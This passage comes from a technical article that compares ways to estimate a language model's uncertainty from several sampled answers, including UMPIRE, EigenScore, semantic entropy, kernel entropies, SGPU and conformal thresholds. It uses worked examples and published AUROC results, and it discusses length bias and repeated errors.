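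UMPIRE can also score images and sounds. Lau and colleagues had two models, NExT-GPT and AnyGPT, generate ten images or audio clips from each caption. They measured quality with CLIP and CLAP scores, which are a neural network's ratings of how well an image or a sound matches its caption. UMPIRE's scores correlated more strongly with poor quality than those of any other method tested, including PUNC, which was designed for generated images. This correlation is weaker evidence than detecting answers that are known to be wrong, because the quality ratings also come from a model.

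### Taking the image away

Lau and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the image or only on the text of the answers. They kept the sampled answers for 3,000 VQAv2 questions but recomputed the probabilities and hidden states after adding noise to the image, replacing it with a black one or removing it. AUROC fell for UMPIRE and length-normalised entropy but hardly changed for EigenScore.

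EigenScore barely changes when the image changes and the text of the answers stays fixed, which shows that the angles between the answers' vectors barely depend on the image once the text is fixed. The UMPIRE paper counts this against EigenScore, on the grounds that a good score should depend on the image. But the model had the image as input when it generated the answers, so the differences among them already reflect it. The answers' probabilities do depend on the image even when the text is fixed, so UMPIRE's sensitivity to the image most likely comes from Q, the part of the score based on those probabilities.

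In a second test, the model wrote new answers from noisy images. UMPIRE's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.804, and EigenScore's from 0.863 to 0.795, so UMPIRE kept its small lead but was no more robust to the noise than EigenScore. Lau and colleagues also report that noise raised UMPIRE's average score by 498% and EigenScore's by only 1.1%. These percentages mean very little because neither score has a natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change the percentages without affecting any ranking.

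### Scoring closed models through an open one

Lau and colleagues score closed models' answers by running them through a smaller open model, the proxy. On 3,000 VQAv2 questions answered by GPT-4o, UMPIRE had an AUROC of 0.890 with LLaVA-1.5-13B as the proxy, 0.893 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.839 with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. On GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, UMPIRE also beat the other methods they tried.

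The experiment that computed U for LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers from six other models also shows what a proxy does to Q and to the full score:

| Model that supplies vectors and probabilities | AUROC, U alone | AUROC, Q alone | AUROC, both | Calibration error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B itself | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.026 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.112 |
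| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.860 | 0.803 | 0.843 | 0.130 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.845 | 0.156 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.171 |
| BakLLaVA-v1 | 0.863 | 0.724 | 0.840 | 0.206 |

Unlike U, Q gets much worse as the proxy becomes less like the closed model. With a proxy, Q estimates the chance that the closed model and the proxy give different answers. If the closed model always answers "Rembrandt" and the proxy gives that answer a probability of 0.3, Q is 0.7, although the closed model's uncertainty is zero.

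Lau and colleagues recommend using a proxy mainly to rank answers and fitting the calibration on labelled examples. With Platt scaling, the calibration error falls to between 0.022 and 0.052.

Their figures also support simply leaving Q out. With four of the six proxies, U alone ranks answers better than the full score. U is also well calibrated on these questions without any labels, with an error of 0.039 to 0.044. The determinant is therefore most useful when the model's own probabilities are unavailable. The proxy that best matched the original was a smaller model from the same family, which users of a closed model may not have.

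### A less favourable test by another group

Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues compared their own method with others, including UMPIRE, which did much worse than theirs. They used four open image models and six datasets, two of them for image classification, and sampled 20 answers per question. A judge model graded the answers.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.755 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.751 |
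| Log-determinant of cosine similarities | 0.746 |
| UMPIRE | 0.723 |
| EigenScore | 0.716 |

This reverses much of the original ranking. Predictive entropy, as they define it, is length-normalised entropy, which trailed UMPIRE by 0.10 in the original tests. UMPIRE also did worse than a plain log-determinant of cosine similarities, which closely resembles U, so adding probabilities seems to have hurt. On OKVQA, which both groups used, UMPIRE averaged about 0.74 over the four models and semantic entropy 0.77. Lau and colleagues had found 0.75 for UMPIRE and 0.71 for semantic entropy.

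Several differences could have contributed. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues counted a question as correct if most of the 20 sampled answers were right, instead of marking a separate low-temperature answer. They also worked from an earlier manuscript of UMPIRE. The number of samples is probably not the reason, because Lau and colleagues gained little from sampling more than five answers. The choice of judge is probably not the reason either, because UMPIRE did worse than semantic entropy with all three judge models that Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues tried.

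The results may depend on the model. In the other group's tests, UMPIRE was only 0.007 behind semantic entropy on a model from LLaVA, the family that Lau and colleagues used most, but 0.055 behind on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But Lau and colleagues also report strong results on other models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the other group found UMPIRE 0.040 behind.

Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues had a stake in their own method and may have put less effort into optimising UMPIRE. But they had no obvious reason to favour semantic entropy over UMPIRE. Their results are a good reason not to assume that UMPIRE's lead will carry over to a new model or dataset.

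Other groups have done little to resolve this question. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on five open image models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, but does not test UMPIRE.

Neither group tested UMPIRE on text-only questions. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues ran text-only tests on TriviaQA and school mathematics but left UMPIRE out of them. The closed models that Lau and colleagues tested all date from 2024 and are far behind today's best. Newer models may spread their probability differently under uncertainty, which would directly affect Q.

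## Other ways to score the same sampled answers

Generating the answers usually takes the most compute, so a system that already has ten of them can often score them by several methods with little extra compute. Most alternatives to the determinant also begin by comparing the answers in pairs. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines several of these scores into one, because one table of comparisons is enough to compute them all.

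### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues later used it to detect confabulations.

A program sorts the answers with an entailment model, another name for the natural language inference models used in steered sampling. It puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. "Rembrandt, in 1642" implies "Rembrandt", but "Rembrandt" doesn't imply "Rembrandt, in 1642", so they go into different groups. The program puts the question in front of each answer because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and implies nothing. After "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

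With p(c) as the share of probability in group c, the score is

SE = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + …]

Ten "Rembrandt" answers form one group and score 0. Nine "Rembrandt" and one "Frans Hals" score −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.33, and a 5–5 split scores 0.69. The log-determinant with a tiny jitter hardly distinguishes the 9–1 split from the 5–5 split. Ten different painters score log 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

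A program can estimate p(c) by counting answers or by adding up the model's probabilities for them. If it adds probabilities, it should include each distinct string only once, even when that string was sampled several times. Suppose the model's probability for "Rembrandt" is 0.9 and nine of the samples are "Rembrandt". Adding 0.9 for each of the nine makes the group's share 8.1 out of 8.2 and lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.07.

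Counting needs only the text of the answers, and it seems to work almost as well. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared both versions on five datasets with Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct. The two versions' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

Two different formulas are called semantic entropy. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues print for estimating it from samples averages −log p(c) over the groups, counting each group once however many answers it contains. A 9–1 split then scores (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20 and a 5–5 split scores 0.69, even though the 5–5 split is more uncertain. Nikitin and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as the definition requires, but the survey by Kang and colleagues repeats the unweighted formula. Comparing published results therefore requires checking which formula the code uses.

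The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers disagree, because the program only has to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45, one for every pair, if they all disagree. Each comparison needs a judgement in both directions.

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity. As Nikitin and colleagues point out, it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". A single grouping mistake can also distort the score substantially. If the entailment model wrongly separates one paraphrase from nine others, the score rises from 0 to 0.33, just as it would if that answer had named a different painter.

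Such mistakes are not rare. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues reproduce an example in which one answer is that mitochondria "produce energy for the cells" and another is that they provide "energy to cells in the body". The entailment model didn't classify these as equivalent, although their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.974. Embeddings tend to produce the opposite mistake, placing contradictory answers close together.

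Grouping answers by their embeddings may work about as well as grouping them by entailment. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with human ones on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect. It tested entailment judged by a language model, entailment judged by a smaller network, and clustering of embeddings. All three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89, and none was clearly best.

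### Counting disagreements

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, avoid sorting answers into groups. For each pair of answers, they average the entailment model's probabilities in the two directions to get a similarity w between 0 and 1. Their simplest score, the degree score, is one minus the average similarity:

U = 1 − (sum of all w_ij) / k²

If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, the formula gives a value close to the share of pairs that disagree. That share is 0 for ten identical answers, 0.20 for the 9–1 split and 0.56 for the 5–5 split. The formula gives 0.18 and 0.50 for the two splits because it also compares each answer with itself. The two measures rank sets of answers the same way as long as k is fixed.

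This score is closely related to Q, the probability term of UMPIRE, but it estimates how often two answers differ by counting instead of using the model's probabilities. It could therefore replace Q for a closed model, removing the need for a proxy model's probabilities. The count is noisier with few answers, but unlike Q, it can treat paraphrases as agreeing.

Lin and colleagues also treat the answers as points in a graph, with the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. They compute the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the graph is:

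Laplacian = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

W contains the similarities, and D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the Laplacian's eigenvalues λ. When the groups are clear-cut, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and the rest are 1, so the score equals the number of groups.

With partial similarities, the score becomes a count that can take fractional values. For two answers with similarity w, the score is 2/(1 + w), which is 2 for unrelated answers, 1 for equivalent ones and 1.33 when w = 0.5. A fractional score suits a pair such as "Olympia" and "Greece", which Lin and colleagues describe as neither the same nor completely different. When they asked which band Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in, ten answers scored slightly above 2. When they asked what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, the answers were more varied and scored almost 6.

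But a count of groups doesn't depend on their sizes. It gives 2 for both the 9–1 and the 5–5 split, a weakness it shares with the log-determinant at a tiny jitter. The eccentricity score has the same problem. It uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors as coordinates for the answers and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. For clear-cut groups, with one eigenvector kept per group, the total distance is the square root of one less than the number of groups, whatever their sizes.

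In tests on three question sets with models such as LLaMA and GPT-3.5, these scores performed about equally well. The way of comparing answers mattered more, and checking for entailment worked better than checking for contradiction. For example, when asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These hardly contradict each other, so the uncertainty score based on contradiction was low, although most of the answers were useless.

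### Kernel language entropy

Kernel language entropy, proposed by Nikitin and colleagues, applies entropy to the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. The program first divides the matrix by the sum of its diagonal entries, so that the eigenvalues add up to 1. It then computes their von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

VNE = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₖ log λₖ)

For nine "Rembrandt" answers and one "Frans Hals" answer at right angles to them, the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and eight zeros. Dividing by ten gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the von Neumann entropy is 0.33, the same as the semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any grouping, some similarity matrix has a von Neumann entropy equal to the semantic entropy. In that matrix, answers from different groups have a similarity of zero, and all entries within a group are equal.

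The log-determinant uses the same eigenvalues but weights them very differently:

| Eigenvalue, as a share of the total | Contribution to the entropy | Contribution to the log-determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | −2.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | −6.91 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00000002 | −20.72 |

A tiny eigenvalue adds almost nothing to the entropy but dominates the log-determinant. Entropy therefore mostly measures how the answers divide among a few main directions, while the log-determinant mostly measures whether they vary at all in the others. Entropy also needs no jitter, because λ log λ goes to zero as λ goes to zero.

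The next table gives these scores for the seven invented sets of answers, using the same vectors as before and assuming that the entailment model groups the answers perfectly.

| Ten sampled answers | Groups | Disagreeing pairs | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One string, ten times | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two painters, 9–1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two painters, 5–5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
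| One painter in four wordings, 4–3–2–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Five painters, 3–3–2–1–1 | 5 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| One painter in ten wordings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Ten painters | 10 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Unlike the log-determinant with a tiny jitter, von Neumann entropy puts both sets of paraphrases well below the 9–1 split.

The advantage shrinks when contradictory answers lie closer together. If answers naming two different painters have a cosine similarity of 0.91 instead of 0, the 5–5 split scores 0.18 and the 9–1 split only 0.08, barely above the 0.07 for ten paraphrases of the same answer. This order is still correct and doesn't require choosing a jitter, but noise could easily reverse it.

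In practice, Nikitin and colleagues build a graph of the answers from entailment verdicts instead of cosines. They check each pair of answers in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the weight of the pair's link for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for a contradiction. They then compute the heat kernel exp(−tL), which describes how heat would spread along the links in time t. Here L = D − W is the graph's unnormalised Laplacian, where W contains the link weights and D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the heat kernel after rescaling.

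With t = 0.3 and clear-cut groups, ten identical answers score 0.15, the 9–1 split 0.53 and the 5–5 split 1.37. The heat hasn't spread evenly at this t, so the scores no longer match semantic entropy and complete agreement no longer scores zero. The ranking of the three sets is unchanged.

The evidence that this improves on semantic entropy is mixed. Nikitin and colleagues tested 60 combinations of model and dataset, and the heat-kernel version did better than the other methods in most comparisons. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.84 against 0.77 for semantic entropy with Llama 2 70B Chat, but only 0.80 against 0.79 with Falcon 40B Instruct. It also had the highest average AUROC of the methods that need no training in tests by Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues. But Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) that with Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than semantic entropy computed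 from simple counts.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023 to measure the diversity of a sample, is the exponential of the von Neumann entropy. It can be read as an effective number of different answers. It is 1 for ten identical answers, 1.4 for the 9–1 split and 2 for the 5–5 split. Taking the exponential doesn't change the ranking, so the Vendi score has the same AUROC as the entropy.

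### Replacing the entailment model with embeddings

Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, keep the heat kernel and the entropy but compute the links from embeddings. They embed each answer together with its question and set the link between two answers to

w = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

where a and b are the two embeddings and σ, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the link weakens with distance. This takes one pass of an embedding model over all the answers, instead of a separate run of the entailment model for every pair.

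For vectors of length 1, the formula becomes exp(−(1 − cosine)/σ²), so the link depends strongly on the bandwidth σ. With σ = 0.1, two paraphrases with a cosine of 0.99 have a link of 0.37, while two contradictory answers with a cosine of 0.91 have a link of about 0.0001. With σ = 0.7, the links are 0.98 and 0.83. A small bandwidth can therefore clearly separate answers whose vectors differ only slightly in angle. Like jitter, the bandwidth determines how small a difference between answers can be and still count.

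Sankalpana and colleagues tried bandwidths from 0.1 to 0.7, and 0.1 worked best throughout. Putting the same question in front of every answer probably pushes the vectors closer together, which would favour a small bandwidth. Since 0.1 was the smallest value tested, a smaller one might do better.

With this bandwidth, the method had the highest average AUROC of those tested, 0.793, across five datasets and six models of about 7 billion parameters. But it roughly tied with semantic entropy in individual comparisons. The models all date from 2023, and choosing σ by its results on the test questions gives the method a small advantage. Still, the results suggest that a system can drop the entailment model without losing accuracy.

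### Comparing each answer with its neighbours

Longer answers are harder to group. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words per answer on their question sets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. On SQuAD, the number of groups rose with average answer length (rank correlation 0.83). If all ten answers are in separate groups, semantic entropy computed from counts is 2.30, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or have nothing in common.

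Their score uses the similarities directly. For each answer i, it adds up an exponential function of the similarity f to every answer j, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answers:

SNNE = −(1/k) × sum over i of log [sum over j of exp(f(i, j)/τ)]

An answer that is similar to many others has a large inner sum, which lowers the uncertainty. With similarities of 0 or 1 and τ = 1, ten identical answers score −3.30, the 9–1 split −3.16 and the 5–5 split −2.92.

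Semantic entropy is again a special case, in which the share of answers in the same group as answer i replaces the inner sum. Each of nine "Rembrandt" answers then contributes −log 0.9 = 0.11, and the single "Frans Hals" answer contributes −log 0.1 = 2.30. The average is 0.33.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that their score is less sensitive to odd answers than a plain average of similarities, because the exponential gives more weight to the closest neighbours. The constant τ controls the strength of this effect. When the similarities are cosines, τ plays the same role as σ² in the embedding-based heat kernel. If τ is too small, an answer's similarity to itself outweighs everything but exact repeats.

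The similarity f can come from word overlap, an entailment model or embeddings. In their tests, the score outperformed semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation. Lexical similarity was the next best text-only method for summaries and translations, which suggests that word overlap is a good guide to shared meaning when outputs are long.

### Scoring one answer instead of the whole question

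Each score so far gives one number per question. In the 9–1 split, a user who receives "Rembrandt" and a user who receives "Frans Hals" would see the same warning, although the model gives one answer far more often than the other.

Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" for a score given to a question and "confidence" for a score given to a particular answer. Their degree measure gives both. An answer's confidence is its average similarity to all k answers, which is 0.9 for "Rembrandt" and 0.1 for "Frans Hals". These confidence scores were generally better than question-level scores at predicting whether an individual answer was correct.

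Semantic density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, adds the model's probabilities. As Kang and colleagues give the formula, the density of an answer y is

SD(y) = [sum over i of p(i) × K(y, i)] / [sum over i of p(i)]

where p(i) is the probability of sampled answer i and K measures how close its embedding is to that of y. An answer scores highly if it lies close to other answers that the model considers probable. If K is 1 for the same painter and 0 otherwise, and each distinct string enters once, "Rembrandt" again scores 0.9 and "Frans Hals" 0.1. Entering every repeat would count its frequency twice, raising "Rembrandt" to 0.99.

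The formula for semantic density uses answer probabilities, so the method requires gray-box access by the survey's definitions, although the survey lists it as black-box.

CoCoA, another score in the survey, combines probability with disagreement as UMPIRE does, but it multiplies one minus the answer's probability by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. "Rembrandt" scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "Frans Hals" scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An answer therefore scores high only if it is both improbable and unlike most of the samples.

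### Learning from the eigenvalues

The log-determinant and von Neumann entropy are fixed functions of the eigenvalues. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues instead train a model to predict from the eigenvalues whether the answers are correct.

Their reason is that real embeddings distort the eigenvalues. For each of 100 questions about images, they generated ten paraphrases of the reference answer and five of an answer with a different meaning. Ideal embeddings would give eigenvalues of 10 and 5. A separate embedding model gave 8.41 and 3.96 on average. The image model's hidden states gave 11.73 and 1.85, which made a fairly even disagreement look lopsided.

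They prove a limit on this distortion, but it is too loose to rule out large errors. For 15 answers, each eigenvalue can be wrong by up to 14.5 times the largest error in any cosine. With the separate embedding model, the largest cosine error was 0.49, so the limit allows each eigenvalue to be wrong by up to 7.1, when all the eigenvalues together add up to 15.

Their method, SGPU, works as follows:

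1. Sample 20 answers to each of a few hundred or more questions, embed them with a small sentence-embedding model, and record the 20 eigenvalues of their similarity matrix in order of size.
2. Label each question by whether most of its 20 answers are correct.
3. Train a Gaussian process classifier, a model that bases each prediction on labelled examples with similar eigenvalues.
4. For a new question, compute the eigenvalues and read off the predicted probability that the answers are correct.

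The classifier also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In one test on questions blind people asked about their photographs, discarding the most uncertain predictions raised the AUROC from 0.848 to 0.879.

SGPU had an average AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.765 for kernel language entropy, the best method that needed no training. This advantage seems to depend on having labelled examples from the same model and task. A version trained on pooled data from several models and datasets averaged 0.766, about the same as kernel language entropy.

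Training doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors, because the eigenvalues are identical whether the repeated answer is right or wrong.

### From a score to a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee attached. It works with any uncertainty score. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, apply it to a variant of semantic entropy:

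1. Run the model on a set of calibration questions with known answers, and keep the scores of the questions it answers correctly.
2. Choose a tolerance α, such as 0.1, and set the threshold so that 90% of these scores are at or below it.
3. For a new question, give the answer if its score is at or below the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The guarantee is that the system will accept a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α:

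P(score ≤ threshold | the answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

For this to hold exactly, the threshold has to be slightly higher, and so more lenient, than a plain percentile. With n correct calibration answers sorted by increasing score, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 100 correct answers and α = 0.1, that is the 91st smallest score instead of the 90th.

The guarantee holds only if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. A threshold calibrated on trivia therefore carries no guarantee for medical questions. The model, sampling settings and scoring procedure must also stay the same. Even then, the guarantee is an average over questions, so the system may reject far more than 10% of correct answers on a particular topic. The guarantee also depends on how answers are labelled. Karimi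 and colleagues label an answer correct if its embedding is close enough to that of the reference, so a contradictory answer can pass.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and its uncertainty score is no better than a random number. With α = 0.1, the system would accept about 540 right answers and 360 wrong ones, so 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong even though the guarantee holds.

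In their abstract, Karimi and colleagues describe a bound on the error rate among accepted answers, but their theorems prove only that the method accepts correct ones. In their experiments, that error rate did stay below the tolerance α, at 0.044, 0.088 and 0.178 for α of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. This is a good result, but the theorems don't guarantee it on other datasets.

Their score gives every answer partial membership of all groups, in proportion to (1 + cosine)/2, rather than assigning each answer to one group. A 9–1 split between two painters whose vectors are at right angles then has group weights of 0.63 and 0.37. Its entropy is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 1 for a 5–5 split. Their worked example gives a much lower 0.55 for nine answers of "Sydney" and one of "Canberra", which the printed formula would produce only if the two cities' vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

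### What each score needs

The table compares the scores on the same sampled answers. A conformal threshold needs whatever its underlying score needs, plus labelled examples.

| Score | Access to the answering model | Extra model | Sensitivity to how often each answer appears | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant with a tiny jitter | Text, or hidden states | Embedding model, unless it uses hidden states | Very low | High |
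| Semantic entropy | Text; probabilities optional | Entailment model | High | Low, unless the grouping fails |
| Degree score | Text | Entailment model | High | Low |
| Sum of Laplacian eigenvalues | Text | Entailment model | Low when groups are clear-cut | Low |
| Kernel language entropy | Text | Entailment or embedding model | High | Low; depends on σ with embeddings |
| Nearest-neighbour score | Text | Entailment or embedding model; none with word overlap | High | Depends on τ and the similarity measure |
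| Semantic density | Text and probabilities | Embedding model | High, through the probabilities | Low if the embeddings are good |
| SGPU | Text, plus labelled examples | Embedding model | Learned from the examples | Learned from the examples |

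## Where diversity scores fail

Some of the favourable results for EigenScore came from tests that graded answers with ROUGE-L. When *The Illusion of Progress* repeated such tests with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, EigenScore's lead over semantic entropy disappeared.

### Labels that penalise long answers

ROUGE-L can mark a right answer as wrong because it is longer than the reference, as in the earlier Rembrandt example. In the re-test, with a cut-off of 0.3, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed, whether or not they were right.

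Three people also marked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions. Of the answers that ROUGE classed as wrong, only 40% were wrong according to the people, compared with 74% for the judge model. Both methods identified 96% of the wrong answers. One passage in the paper calls ROUGE's precision high, but the paper's table and abstract show that it was low. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages exaggerate ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers.

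Such labels favour any score that rises with answer length, because they count long right answers as errors. The table gives the average AUROC over Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with ten sampled answers per question:

| Score and model | No examples in prompt: ROUGE | No examples: judge | Five examples in prompt: ROUGE | Five examples: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.761 | 0.747 |
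| EigenScore, Mistral-7B | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral-7B | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.750 | 0.732 |

With ROUGE labels, EigenScore ranks answers better than semantic entropy in all four comparisons, but with the judge's labels it ranks them worse in all four. The five examples, which show the model the expected answer format, reduce EigenScore's drop from 0.077 to 0.014 on Llama and from 0.161 to 0.066 on Mistral. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from answers that are longer than the reference.

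Length can easily distort the results. In a further experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the repetition added no information.

UMPIRE kept its lead on image questions when the grading changed from exact match to ROUGE-L or a judge model. But those answers were only a word or a phrase, so length could have little effect, and the result is weak evidence about full-sentence answers.

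### Scores that follow answer length

EigenScore rises with answer length. Its correlation with length was 0.826 on Llama and 0.894 on Mistral, so a linear fit on length alone would account for 68% and 80% of its variance. Semantic entropy was less strongly correlated with length, at 0.436 on Llama and 0.631 on Mistral, so the same fit would account for 19% and 40% of its variance.

Wording may explain the difference, although the paper doesn't test this. Suppose an answer has five places where the model chooses between two equally likely phrasings. The answer then has 32 versions, and ten samples will contain few exact repeats. A one-word answer may have only one version. The log-determinant is sensitive to small differences in wording, so it tends to rise with the number of versions. Semantic entropy treats all the versions as one answer if it groups them correctly.

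A correlation with length isn't necessarily a fault, because wrong answers in these tests did tend to be longer, even with the judge's labels. The question is whether EigenScore adds anything to a simple word count. These are the average AUROCs with the judge's labels:

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
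| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of a single answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

On Mistral, the average length beats EigenScore, and the length of a single answer nearly matches it. On Llama, the standard deviation of the lengths slightly beats EigenScore. Semantic entropy beats every length measure on both models, but it beats the best one by only about 0.02.

This result is damaging for EigenScore on sentence-length answers. Anyone testing a log-determinant score should include answer length as a baseline and check whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones of similar length. The simplest remedy is to ask for short answers, although the two models often ignored instructions to be brief.

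### When every sample repeats the same error

Better labels don't help with repeated errors, which are invisible to any score based only on how answers differ. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, gives some idea of the damage. *OpenHalDet* tested the same detectors on TruthfulQA and on ordinary trivia. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B:

| Detector | What it uses | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
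|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Spread of sampled answers | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Lexical similarity | Spread of sampled answers | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | A classifier trained on hidden states | 0.85 | 0.86 |

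On TruthfulQA, EigenScore falls almost to the level of guessing. The other methods that need no training also fall, by 0.10 to 0.18, while SAPLMA holds steady. Repeated misconceptions would produce this pattern, but they may not be the only cause, because TruthfulQA answers are often full sentences, which vary more in wording and are harder to mark.

Results on a much larger model suggest that repeated errors can make up most of a model's errors. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. One method counts the groups of equivalent answers among the samples. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.831 for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.572 for DeepSeek-V3.

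An AUROC that low limits how often DeepSeek-V3's samples can have varied on the questions it got wrong. Suppose all the samples agreed on 95% of the questions it got right. If they also agreed on only half of the questions it got wrong, the AUROC would be at least 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71. For the AUROC to be as low as 0.572, the samples must have agreed on at least about 80% of the questions it got wrong.

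This estimate comes from a single figure and depends on the assumed 95%. With 80% instead, the minimum is 57%. Labelling errors would also inflate the estimate, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like a repeated error. Even so, the drop fits Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors don't become rarer as models grow.

Post-training may add to the problem. In the toy experiment by Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, the model trained only for quality kept recommending the same city. Similar training on factual questions could make a model repeat its most likely answer more often, even when it is wrong.

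The effect of reasoning is less clear. Althoubi found that a reasoning mode made wrong answers match more often. But when Ou and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-3B to reason before answering, the AUROC of the degree score on school mathematics rose from 0.671 to 0.822. Reasoning can make the remaining errors more alike and still improve the ranking, if it also makes the sampled answers agree more often when the model is right.

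### Signals that don't need disagreement

One remedy is to rank questions by token probability when all the sampled answers agree, and to use the diversity score only when they differ. A model that gives "Rembrandt" a probability of 0.9 will repeat it in all ten samples 35% of the time, and one that gives it 0.99 will do so 90% of the time. The ten answers look the same in both cases, but the probabilities show that the first model is less sure. UMPIRE does something similar by adding its probability term to every score.

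Token probabilities help when the sampled answers agree partly by luck. They help much less with a firmly learned misconception, which may have a probability of 0.99. In *OpenHalDet*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B and 0.56 with Llama-3.2-3B, so token probabilities alone detect common falsehoods poorly.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) instead uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, is

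p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two candidate tokens, logits of 10 and 2 give the first a probability of 0.9997, and so do logits of 5 and −3. The probabilities discard the overall level of the logits, which might be higher for facts the model has seen often.

This idea calls for caution because standard training adjusts a model according to its probabilities and never directly rewards it for setting a meaningful overall level. The level may still carry information about what the model knows, but it could also reflect the topic or how common a word is. Only tests on questions where all the samples agree can show whether the level helps with repeated errors.

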